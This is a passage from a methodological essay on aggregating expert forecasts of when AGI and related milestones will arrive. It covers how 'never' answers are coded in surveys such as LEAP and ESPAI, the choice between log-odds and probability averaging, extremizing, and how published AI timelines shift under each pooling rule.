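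Forcing everyone to give a date hides the probability they assign to "never". Half of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues put the chance of "never" at 10% or more, and for anyone above 10%, there is no year by which the milestone is 90% likely. The fixed-probabilities version of the question did not accept "never", so these people had to invent a year. The median answer for the 90% year was 2100, but researchers who were given fixed dates instead put the median probability by 2100 at 70%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the fixed-probabilities dates earlier and less reliable.

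### LEAP's 80% and its 2050

The eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

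The institute's post summarizes this as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. Here s is 20%, the chance that the event doesn't happen before 2100. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall ones:

| Year | Chance by then, given AGI before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

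The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the curve's 50% point in 2050 and its 75% point in 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. A straight line tends to give a slightly late year, because curves like this usually flatten as they rise. A log-normal curve through the same two points, with waits counted from 2026, gives 2056. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, also gave a median answer of 80%, with a median conditional year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40%.

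Multiplying the medians gives only an approximation, because the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 30%, 80% and 100%. Their estimates of the chance that it arrives by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, are 10%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The product of the medians is 40%. The median of the three overall chances is also 40% if the experts who are more doubtful about AGI also expect it later. But if the expert who said 30% puts the conditional chance at 50%, and the expert who said 80% puts it at 10%, the overall chances are 15%, 8% and 90%, with a median of 15%. Another pairing gives a median of 50%. People who doubt AGI probably do tend to expect it later, which would keep the error small, but confirming that requires the individual answers.

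With those answers, it is better to build each expert's overall curve first and then pool the curves. Averaging the conditional curves would give equal weight to the dates from an expert who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of ever arriving and one who is sure it will. In a linear pool of overall curves, each expert's conditional dates are weighted in proportion to 1 − s, so the first expert's dates get a twentieth of the weight of the second's.

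"Not before 2100" also differs from "never". The difference doesn't affect the 50% year, since the formula holds for any year before the horizon, but it matters for the 90% year, which may fall in the 2100s or not exist. The data of Dreksler and colleagues give a rough idea of how the remaining probability can split between later dates and "never". Their researchers gave a mean probability of 61% by 2100 and 29% for "never", which leaves 10% for dates after 2100. About a quarter of the probability not assigned to this century was therefore for a later date. Their milestone is too different from AGI for this proportion to be applied to LEAP.

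The horizon also makes conditional dates earlier. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of AGI is the same every year, starting in 2026, and puts the 50% year at 2100. Conditional on arrival before 2100, the expert's median year is 2057. A reader who saw only that date would think the expert's 50% year was more than 40 years earlier than it is.

Finally, the event being forecast is a panel's agreement that a system meets the definition. Members could take years to agree, or might dispute it indefinitely, and either would make the forecast later than one for AGI itself. The institute's wording of the question also lacks the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, which is included in ESPAI's HLMI question and Müller and Bostrom's. Some of LEAP's 20% may therefore reflect the risk of war or a long halt to AI development, rather than doubt about the technology.

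### ESPAI's 100 million years

Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the number they chose for "never". That is true of their method, which averages probabilities, but an average of years would depend heavily on that number. In the raw answers on FAOL, the mean 50% date is 784,000 years away, while the median is 70 years away.

If a share d of respondents say "never", the analyst codes it as C years, and everyone else's mean is m, then

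mean = d × C + (1 − d) × m

About half of the 774 people who answered on FAOL (roughly 390) gave years. Three answers of 100 million years among those 390 add about 770,000 years to the mean, which is nearly all of it. If AI Impacts had coded "never" as a billion years, the mean would have been about ten times as long, but the median would have stayed at 70 years. Dropping those three people would also hardly change the median.

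In an average of probabilities, three people out of 774 can move the pooled curve by at most 0.4 percentage points at any date, however "never" is coded. Where the curve is steep, that shifts the date by a few months. The shift is about a decade in the flat upper part of the FAOL curve, which in the published version rises from 50% in the 2110s to 80% in 2843.

Curve fitting makes the results even less sensitive to the number used to code "never", but this is less reassuring because the method discards the "never" answer. Suppose someone answers 15 years for a 10% chance, 60 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. This person thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the milestone will never happen. But a gamma curve always rises to 100%, and the one that minimizes squared error passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after a little under 160 years. By year 1,000 it is practically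 at 100%, so coding "never" as 1,000 years or as 100 million gives the same curve.

The zeros in the fixed-years format are a bigger concern than the typed answers because they are much more common. At least 15% of the people who received that format, or nearly 60 respondents, gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, while only about three typed "never" at the 50% level. Any gamma curve that stays close to zero for 50 years fits three zeros almost perfectly, whether it then rises in the 22nd century or in the year 10,000, so the date of the rise depends on the fitting software. This is harmless for the first 50 years, but after that the pooled curve treats these respondents as certain that full automation will arrive, at a date none of them gave. The 80% date of 2843 probably depends more on how the software treated these zeros than on respondents' beliefs about the 29th century.

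A reanalysis could give each person a curve that can level off below 100%. Three answers are too few to estimate the ceiling for most people, since answers of 0%, 5% and 20% are consistent with any ceiling above 20%. Computing the pooled curve twice would still be useful, once with everyone rising to 100% and once with everyone staying at their last stated probability. The second version gives a lower bound on respondents' probabilities for later dates. For FAOL, the mean probability within 50 years was 25% in the fixed-years format, so half of the pool would stay at 25% and the whole pool might reach 50% far later or never. Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem by letting forecasters leave probability beyond the last date on the scale.

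### What people mean by it

Some respondents mean "never" literally. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, some of those who gave enormous numbers commented that they thought the scenario was impossible or would never happen. Such disbelief used to be common. Müller and Bostrom report a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College in which 41% of 123 people said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The view that machines will never have subjective experience is a familiar philosophical position, and progress in AI capabilities would not have to change it.

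The same person can appear to rule out HLMI on one question but not on another. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches to HLMI. Anyone who believed that should have ticked "never" at every probability level, but only seven respondents did so at 50%, and two at 10%. At least 23 of the roughly 30 must therefore have given a year for the 50% level or left the question blank.

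A poll that allows only one answer doesn't show how likely each respondent thinks "never" is. Walsh describes a 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni in which 25% of 80 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said that superintelligence would never arrive. The other choices were the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, and more than 25 years. A Fellow who gave "never" a 40% chance and spread the rest over the three periods could reasonably have picked "never". The 25% therefore measures neither the probability that the Fellows as a group gave to "never" nor the share who were sure of it.

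Others use "never" to object to the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire at all, calling it "biased and … a waste of time". No coding rule can recover the opinion of someone who doesn't respond. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents to take part and got three replies. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three replies are too few to settle the question.

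Objections to a vague question can look like disbelief in the technology. Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel several times about a highly intelligent machine. In the first round, the upper quartile was "never". It fell to 2025 when they reworded the item to describe a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, then to 2000 after they explained that "comprehends" meant only responding to printed questions. We can't attribute the whole drop to the rewording, because panelists also saw summaries of each other's answers and the membership changed between rounds. The panel was also small, with about 15 people, so a quarter of it was only about four. A similar problem could affect forecasts of FAOL, because respondents may disagree about what it takes for a machine to do an occupation.

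"Never" and 0% can also be small probabilities rounded down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about milestones that might plausibly occur within about three years, such as fully self-driving cars being available by the end of 2021. Of 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%. Few of them could have had good reason to be certain, so many people evidently use 0% to mean "very unlikely". If a quarter of experts round this way over three years, some of the zeros for FAOL within 50 years were probably rounded down from 1% or 2%.

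The right way to treat a "never" depends on what the respondent meant. A literal "never" goes last in a ranking of years, or counts as zero in an average of probabilities. A protest is closer to a missing answer, so dropping it is defensible. A rounded zero should become a small positive probability. In an average of probabilities, changing E's answer from 0% to 2% raises the panel's chance by 2050 by only 0.4 points, while dropping E as a protest raises it by about 11 points. When an analyst averages log-odds instead, a single exact zero can determine the whole result.

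Surveys rarely collect enough information to tell the two apart, but an analyst can compute the result both ways. For Müller and Bostrom's 50% date, the two results are the 50th and 52nd percentiles of the years given, which should be close together. For their 90% date, they are the 50th and 60th percentiles. A future survey could avoid most of the guesswork with one extra question asking people who answer "never" or 0% whether they think the milestone is impossible, very unlikely or badly defined.

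## Averaging log-odds and extremizing

On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is as big a step as going from 50% to 9%. Averaging on this scale therefore gives a very doubtful expert far more influence than averaging probabilities does. To apply the rule, the analyst converts each expert's probability pᵢ to log-odds, averages the results, and converts the average back to a probability:

ℓᵢ = ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

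ℓ̄ = (1/k) Σ ℓᵢ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ̄))

Multiplying the k odds and taking the k-th root gives the same result.

Suppose one expert gives a milestone a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying these odds, which gives 1 to 891, and taking the square root, which gives about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The plain average is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the log-odds average falls to 1.0%, while the plain average falls only to 5.05%.

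Averaging the log-odds of the five-expert panel gives a probability of 0.41 by 2050, compared with a mean of 0.46 and a median of 0.50. E's 0.02 means odds of 49 to 1 against, while A's 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 in favor, so E outweighs A.

Repeating the calculation for every year gives a pooled curve, which can be very narrow. The table uses the earlier example of two experts, whose normal curves are centered on 2040 and 2060 and have standard deviations of 5 years.

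| | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging | Log-odds averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% year | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Width of the 80% interval | 28 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 25% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Chance of arrival within two years of 2050 | 5% | 31% | 45% |

The log-odds curve is even narrower than the quantile average, which was too narrow in more than half of Cooke's expert panels. The first expert gives a 50% chance by 2040, and the second gives about one in 30,000. The second figure comes from the tail of a normal curve, and few survey respondents could defend it. If the second expert's curve had a thicker tail and gave 1% by 2040, the pooled chance would be 9% instead of 0.6%.

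*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that, with two experts, the plain average and the log-odds average both exceed 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. The two rules therefore give the same 50% year, but with three or more experts they can give different ones.

### One exact zero

The log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, so a single expert who says 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, whatever everyone else says. Likewise, a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the average is undefined, and software that returns 50% is following its own convention, as Tammet and colleagues note.

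Analysts usually make the rule usable by winsorizing, which replaces each 0 or 1 with a limit slightly inside the range. The result then depends on the limit. The table shows the panel's pooled chance by 2050 for different answers from E. Each middle row also shows the result when E answers 0% and the analyst replaces it with the answer in that row.

| E's probability by 2050 | Mean | Log-odds average |
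|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46% | 41% |
| 1% | 46% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 19% |
| One in a million | 46% | 9% |
| 0 | 46% | 0% |

Both ends of that range have some justification. Tammet and colleagues use a limit of one in a million when they score pooled forecasts, and with that limit the panel's forecast is 9%. Someone who thinks respondents write 0% for "very unlikely" might choose 1%, which raises the forecast to 38%.

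A larger survey reduces this problem only if a smaller share of its answers are zeros. If a share z of the answers are zeros, making the limit used in place of zero ten times smaller multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−z). At least 15% of ESPAI's fixed-years respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and with a 15% share, each tenfold reduction in the limit cuts the pooled odds by 29%. People who answer in whole percentages should round to zero only below 0.5%, which gives an upper bound for the limit, but the answers don't provide a lower bound.

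### The dispute over the two averages

The researcher Jaime Sevilla has recommended log-odds averaging as a default, partly on the grounds that a plain average discards information from confident experts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider gives it either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The plain average is about 5% in both cases, while the log-odds average is 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

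The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, starting from the fact that an extreme probability need not come from strong evidence. Suppose one expert gives a particular sequence of 20 coin flips a chance of about one in a million, and another gives it 10%. Only the second expert is claiming to know something about the coin. Similarly, someone who gives an AI milestone a 0.1% chance within three years may only be reporting how rarely such things happen in that time, while someone who says 10% may have seen an unpublished result.

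Sevilla's argument works when the more extreme experts are also better informed. One reply to the post describes a model in which they usually are. All the experts watch the same evidence build up, but each stops at a random moment. Those who stop later know everything the earlier ones know and tend to give more extreme probabilities. In the simulations behind that reply, log-odds averaging beats plain averaging, and the gap grows as the evidence becomes more volatile. The model has some relevance to AI researchers, because they differ in how closely they follow the field.

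Sevilla also cites a property called external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and Bayesian updating can happen in either order. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. If all the experts agree on the ratio L, each one's log-odds rise by ln L, and so does the average. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, then see evidence with a ratio of 4:

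| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds averaging | 57% | 57% |
| Plain averaging | 63% | 55% |

The mismatch under plain averaging disappears if the evidence also changes the experts' weights. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 20% chance if it isn't. The expert who said 10% should have given the evidence a 26% chance of appearing, and the one who said 50% should have given it a 50% chance. Once it appears, the second expert should get about twice the weight of the first, 0.66 against 0.34. The weighted average of their updated probabilities, 31% and 80%, is then 63%, the same as averaging their original probabilities and then updating. External Bayesianity is therefore an advantage only for analysts who keep the weights fixed however well each expert anticipated the evidence. Survey analysts usually do this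 for convenience, and it doesn't make the pooled forecast more accurate.

The choice of average also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Under the Brier score, reporting the plain average of 30% improves on the expected score from picking one expert at random by 0.04, whether or not the event happens. Under the log score, reporting the log-odds average of 25% improves on it by 0.11 either way. Under each score, any other number would do worse than that average in one of the two outcomes. An analyst who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has a reason to use both the log score and the log-odds average.

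### Probabilities that fail to add up

*Average probabilities, not log odds* mainly argues that averaging log-odds can give mutually exclusive events probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose a milestone must arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2060, or later. Three experts each give a different period a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log-odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while averaging their probabilities gives every period a third, for a total of 100%.

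Some replies to the post suggest rescaling the three figures to add up to 100%. Another reply points out that the chance of arrival before 2040 would then depend on which other questions the analyst asked. That chance would be 32.5% if the survey asked only about that period and 33.3% if it asked about all three.

A difference of less than one point hardly matters, but the same problem can be much larger for timelines. The log-odds curve for the experts at 2040 and 2060 gives a 45% chance of arrival within two years of 2050. If the analyst instead asked both experts directly about that four-year window, each would say about 5%, and the log-odds average would also be about 5%. Log-odds averaging can therefore give either 45% or 5% for the same beliefs, depending on how the analyst divides up the dates, while the linear pool gives 5% both ways. This is a serious objection to log-odds averaging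 for anyone who wants a whole curve and not just one probability.

Another objection to log-odds averaging is its effect on decisions. Suppose a funder can choose between a sure benefit of 10 units and a gamble that pays 500 units with probability p, and two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 units under the plain average and about 5 under the log-odds average, so the funder would take the gamble in the first case and the sure benefit in the second. If the second expert instead put p at one in a billion, a funder using log-odds averaging would refuse the gamble even for a prize of 500,000 units, although the other expert gives it a 10% chance.

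That would be a terrible decision if each expert had an even chance of being right, because the gamble would be worth about 25,000 units. But the argument assumes that one expert is right and the other's forecast adds no information. The size of the prize affects how much an error matters, but it isn't evidence of which probability is correct.

Two replies to the post illustrate this with the same ten numbers. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in 10. The plain average is 1%, which would make tickets look like a very good investment, while the log-odds average is about one in 20 million. In the other, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known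 variant of the Covid virus, and says one in 10. The plain average is much closer to the truth in this case, so no formula that uses only the ten numbers can be right in both.

### How much the choice costs

Tammet and colleagues describe a case in which averaging log-odds is exactly correct for a yes-or-no question, although the post also claims that it never is. Two sources have independent evidence, but both are overconfident and report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Averaging the log-odds halves each report and adds them, which gives the right answer. Averaging the probabilities is exactly correct when one of the two reports applies and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of a "yes" if it means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the chance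 of a "yes" is 55%.

They simulated these situations and measured how far each rule's log score fell short of the best possible one. These losses are in bits per question. The last column is for multiplying the two sources' odds, which is the right rule when the sources are calibrated, have independent evidence and started from 50%.

| Situation | Plain average | Log-odds average | Multiplying the odds |
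|---|---|---|---|
| One report applies, nobody knows which | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, calibrated sources | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The two averages are never more than 0.02 bits apart. They would differ more on questions with very extreme probabilities, which are rare in these simulations. On ordinary questions, an analyst loses much more by multiplying the odds when they should have averaged, or the reverse.

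### Extremizing

Multiplying two sources' odds doubles their average log-odds. Extremizing generalizes this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

ℓ* = a × ℓ̄

This raises the pooled odds to the power a. With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84% (odds of 49 to 9), and the five-expert panel's 41% becomes 32%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change.

Extremizing is meant to correct the underconfidence of averaged forecasts, which *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes as lying too close to the base rate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, credit Baron and colleagues (2014) with the explanation that each forecaster should stay closer to the middle than the combined evidence would justify, because others may have useful information they lack. Averaging the forecasts does not remove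 this caution.

Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads at 2/3. If both experts report 2/3, any average of their reports is also 2/3, but they have seen two heads between them, so the right estimate is 3/4.

How far to extremize depends on how much information the experts share. Tammet and colleagues calculated the best factor for two sources in four situations:

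| What the two reports are based on | Best factor a |
|---|---|
| The same evidence | 1 |
| One shared observation and one private observation each | 1.2 |
| Independent evidence | 2 |
| Independent evidence, with each source reporting half its justified log-odds | 4 |

In the second case, even the best single factor leaves a loss of 0.044 bits per question, because the right correction depends on whether the shared observation agrees with the private ones, and that varies by question. Partly shared information is also the most realistic description of a panel of AI researchers. Overconfidence lowers every factor in the table. If two sources see the same evidence and both double their log-odds, the best factor is 0.5, which pulls the forecast toward 50%.

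### Away from what?

Multiplying log-odds pushes a forecast away from 50%, which is right only if the experts started from 50%. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) shows that adding up log-odds without subtracting the shared starting point, or prior, counts it twice. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%. Pushing 25% toward zero would be a mistake in the second case. If ℓ₀ is the prior's log-odds, the general formula is

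ℓ* = ℓ₀ + a × (ℓ̄ − ℓ₀)

Neyman and Roughgarden push the experts' average away from the prior by a factor that doesn't depend on knowing how much information the experts share. The factor has the best guaranteed performance for two experts, assuming that each additional expert's information adds less when you already have more. It is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches 1.73 as the number grows. With five experts, plain averaging guarantees at least 34% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence could achieve, and extremizing raises the guarantee to 41%.

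These factors are a compromise between two extremes. The ideal factor equals the number of experts if they know entirely different things, and 1 if they all know the same thing. The factors apply to the estimates themselves, as in the coin example, so using them on log-odds is an additional assumption. The guarantee fails when pieces of information are useful only in combination. For example, if two people each see one random bit and the question is whether the bits differ, both will say 50%, although together they know the answer.

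### What extremizing does to a timeline

Applied to a whole curve F(t), extremizing with factor a gives

F*(t) = F(t)^a / ( F(t)^a + (1 − F(t))^a )

The extremized probability equals 50% exactly when F(t) does, so the 50% year does not change. In the new 10% year, the extremized odds are 1 to 9, so the original odds are 1 to 9^(1/a). With a = 2, that is 1 to 3, or 25%. The old 25% year therefore becomes the new 10% year, and by the same reasoning the old 75% year becomes the new 90% year.

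| Factor a | Old level that becomes 10% | Old level that becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 81% |
| 1.73 | 22% | 78% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 32% | 68% |

For the experts at 2040 and 2060, extremizing with a factor of 2 narrows the linear pool's 80% interval from 2036–2064 to 2040–2060 and cuts the chance of arrival by 2040 from 25% to 10%.

Extremizing also changes the probability of "never", even though it adds no evidence about whether the milestone is possible. With a factor of 2, a curve that levelled off at 80% now levels off at 94%, so the probability of "never" falls from 20% to 6%. A curve that levelled off at 40% now levels off at 31%, so the probability of "never" rises from 60% to 69%.

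Choosing a prior is harder for a date than for a single event. Pushing every year's probability away from 50% amounts to assuming that the experts started with the same 50% chance of arrival by 2030, by 2040 and by 2100, which no one would start with. A proper correction needs a prior that covers every year, and experts who disagree about AI probably don't share one.

Shared errors are a further danger. In the earlier example, five experts each state a standard deviation of 5 years but have private errors of 10 years. The table shows how often the 80% interval of their linear pool would contain the true date if a bell curve approximates the pool.

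| | No shared error | Shared error of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | over 99% | 77% |
| Linear pool extremized by a factor of 2 | 88% | 47% |

Extremizing improves calibration when experts' errors are independent. But if the experts share a large error, as AI researchers probably do, extremizing turns a reasonable interval into one that misses the true value more than half the time.

### Evidence from the geopolitical tournaments

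Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from forecasting tournaments that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events, most of which resolved within a year. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives.

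Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, tried adjusting forecasts before or after averaging, on both the probability and the log-odds scale. Among their simpler models, the best first corrected each person's forecasts for systematic bias and then averaged the log-odds. It improved on the plain average's Brier score by 26.7% and was more accurate on 86% of the questions. This gain includes the effects of both the bias correction and the change of scale.

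Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues help explain such results in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They found that in geopolitical tournaments, plain averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods also reduce bias and make better use of the information spread across forecasters, which fits the theoretical case for extremizing.

The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, extremized its pooled forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) raises the possibility that the scoring system rewarded this. Some questions closed as soon as the event happened, and forecasters' daily scores were averaged over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the question period and no chance afterwards. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.168, while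 a forecast of 75% has an expected score of 0.150, which is better because lower scores are better. Under a proper score, the honest forecast would score better, with 0.240 against 0.263.

This can't explain much of the advantage of extremizing. In the same setup, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% should report 46%, which is closer to 50%. The scoring rewards raising probabilities, which makes them more extreme only when they start above 50%, but most events in the tournament didn't happen. The paper also points out that the winning team selected, trained and grouped its forecasters carefully, so its victory wasn't a clean test of any pooling rule.

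### Twenty-one rules on three datasets

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 aggregation rules on three datasets, though only some of the rules could be used on all three. In one dataset, 25 participants judged whether 25 findings in social and behavioral science had replicated. The other two came from the IARPA tournament and covered 155 and 304 events. Participants in the replication study and the smaller tournament dataset followed the IDEA protocol, in which people investigate a question, give a private estimate, discuss their differences, and then estimate again.

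An extremized mean did best on at least three of the four performance measures in each dataset, and the plain mean did worst on at least two. On the replication data, log-odds averaging without extremizing was mediocre on everything except calibration, which is unreliable with so few questions. The differences in accuracy were small. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 on the replication data, from 0.09 to 0.10 on the smaller tournament dataset, and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the larger one. Hanea and colleagues don't consider any of the differences significant.

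They also chose the strength of the extremizing to maximize performance on the same outcomes they used for scoring, an advantage most of the other rules lacked. On the replication data, the chosen curve turns 60% into 77% and 70% into 94%, which is roughly equivalent to multiplying the log-odds by 3. Extremizing this strongly works only if the average is usually on the right side of 50%. It was for more than 84% of questions in these datasets, but Hanea and colleagues warn that extremizing will do badly where that share is low, and nobody knows what the share would be for questions like whether HLMI will arrive by 2040.

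### Metaculus and the changing crowd

The forecasting site Metaculus provides a larger set of outcomes. Sevilla scored several rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds average | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
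| Log-odds average, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds average, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds average, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Log-odds averaging beat the plain mean by 0.022 on the log score, but the gap shrank to 0.005 when each rule had its own best extremizing factor. Most of the advantage of log-odds averaging on this site therefore came from its more extreme forecasts, which an analyst could also get by extremizing the plain mean. Weighting by recency mattered more than the choice between the two averages. Without recency weighting, the plain mean's log score was 0.439.

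The last row supports pushing forecasts away from the base rate instead of 50%, since 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Forecasters couldn't have known that exact figure in advance, although it seems to have been fairly stable over time. The factors of 1.55 and 1.60 also came from the questions used to score them. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did about as well without being fitted to those questions, so its result is better evidence that extremizing helped.

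The size of the extremizing factor also matters. In an earlier comparison on about 850 questions, a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the log-odds average but worsened its log score from 0.371 to 0.387. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, so it worsens sooner when forecasts are extremized too far.

The benefit of extremizing also depended on when people made the forecasts. By the site's own measure, the Metaculus crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterward. Extremizing corrects underconfidence, so it had less to correct in the later period. A rolling test fitted the extremizing factor to the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized forecasts were practically no better than the plain log-odds average. A factor fitted to a crowd's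 past can go out of date as the crowd improves, or as its members start to see and copy one another's forecasts.

### Tests with AI forecasters

Recent tests often pool forecasts from AI models, which can answer the same question many times. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging ten forecasts is far better than using one, and that the median and a trimmed mean perform about as well as the plain mean. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), log-odds averaging doesn't consistently beat plain averaging across repeated runs of a forecasting system. The researchers prefer log-odds averaging on one benchmark, but describe that preference as empirical. Their proof that averaging helps covers only the plain mean.

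Theory would predict small differences here. Repeated runs of one system draw on much the same information, so there is little private evidence to combine, and averaging mostly removes noise. Forecasts from different models may contain more private evidence. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) pools forecasts from several models, using both plain and log-odds pooling. It learns the weights for both from the models' past forecasts, so the data determine how far to extremize.

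There is no such record for long-range AI timelines, and a wrong guess about the factor worsens the expected score. Suppose the right pooled probability is 80% and the analyst extremizes it to 94%. The expected log score gets worse by 0.115. If 94% is right and the analyst leaves the forecast at 80%, it gets worse by only 0.081. Under the Brier score, the two mistakes worsen the expected score equally. An analyst who can't tell whether a panel's members share their information or their errors therefore has a reason, at least under the log score, to leave the factor at 1.

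## Published AI timelines recomputed under each rule

In the published AI timelines, changing the pooling rule usually moves the early and late dates much more than the 50% year. The table below lists eight pooled forecasts. The first three come from analyses of ESPAI's 2023 answers by Grace and colleagues and by Adamczewski. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests, combined eight forecasts of AGI by its members. Atkinson pooled the same eight differently while updating a review of AI timelines by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI also published two pools of its own. The last row is from Metaculus.

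| Forecast | Rule | Early year | 50% year | Late year | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Mean of probabilities | 2031 (20%) | 2047 | 2110 (80%) | The question format |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Mean of probabilities | 2051 (20%) | 2116 | 2843 (80%) | Guesses about the far tail |
| ESPAI, both questions | Median | 2048 (20%) | 2073 | 2103 (80%) | The weight on each question |
| Samotsvety | Mean of years | 2026 (10%) | 2041 | 2164 (90%) | Two missing 90% years |
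| The same, by Atkinson | Log-odds average of fitted curves | 2024 (10%) | 2043 | 2104 (90%) | Curves that must reach 100% |
| Epoch AI, five judgment-based forecasts | Weighted log-odds average | 2025 (10%) | 2045 | 2107 (90%) | Little, since most inputs agree |
| Epoch AI, five models | Weighted linear pool | 2032 (10%) | 2089 | 3022 (90%) | The pooling rule |
| Metaculus in October 2022, from Epoch AI | Recency-weighted median | 2025 (10%) | 2039 | 2193 (90%) | Who has forecast lately |

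These forecasts define the milestone in different ways, so only rows based on the same answers show the effect of a rule. (For FAOL, Adamczewski puts the 50% year of the averaged curve at 2110, not 2116. The curve is so flat there that the difference is at most about three percentage points.)

### What merging did and what the median did

Adamczewski's 50% year of 2073 is 26 years later than the HLMI date of 2047. He merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, took medians instead of means, and fitted different curves. The new curves made little difference, so most of the gap comes from the merging and the medians.

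One way to separate them is to merge the questions but keep the mean. With equal weights, the merged mean at each year is halfway between the two published curves. The middle row of this table is an estimate, interpolated between the published points on a logarithmic scale of waiting times.

| ESPAI 2023 | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
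| Both questions, mean | about 2036 | about 2071 | about 2280 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

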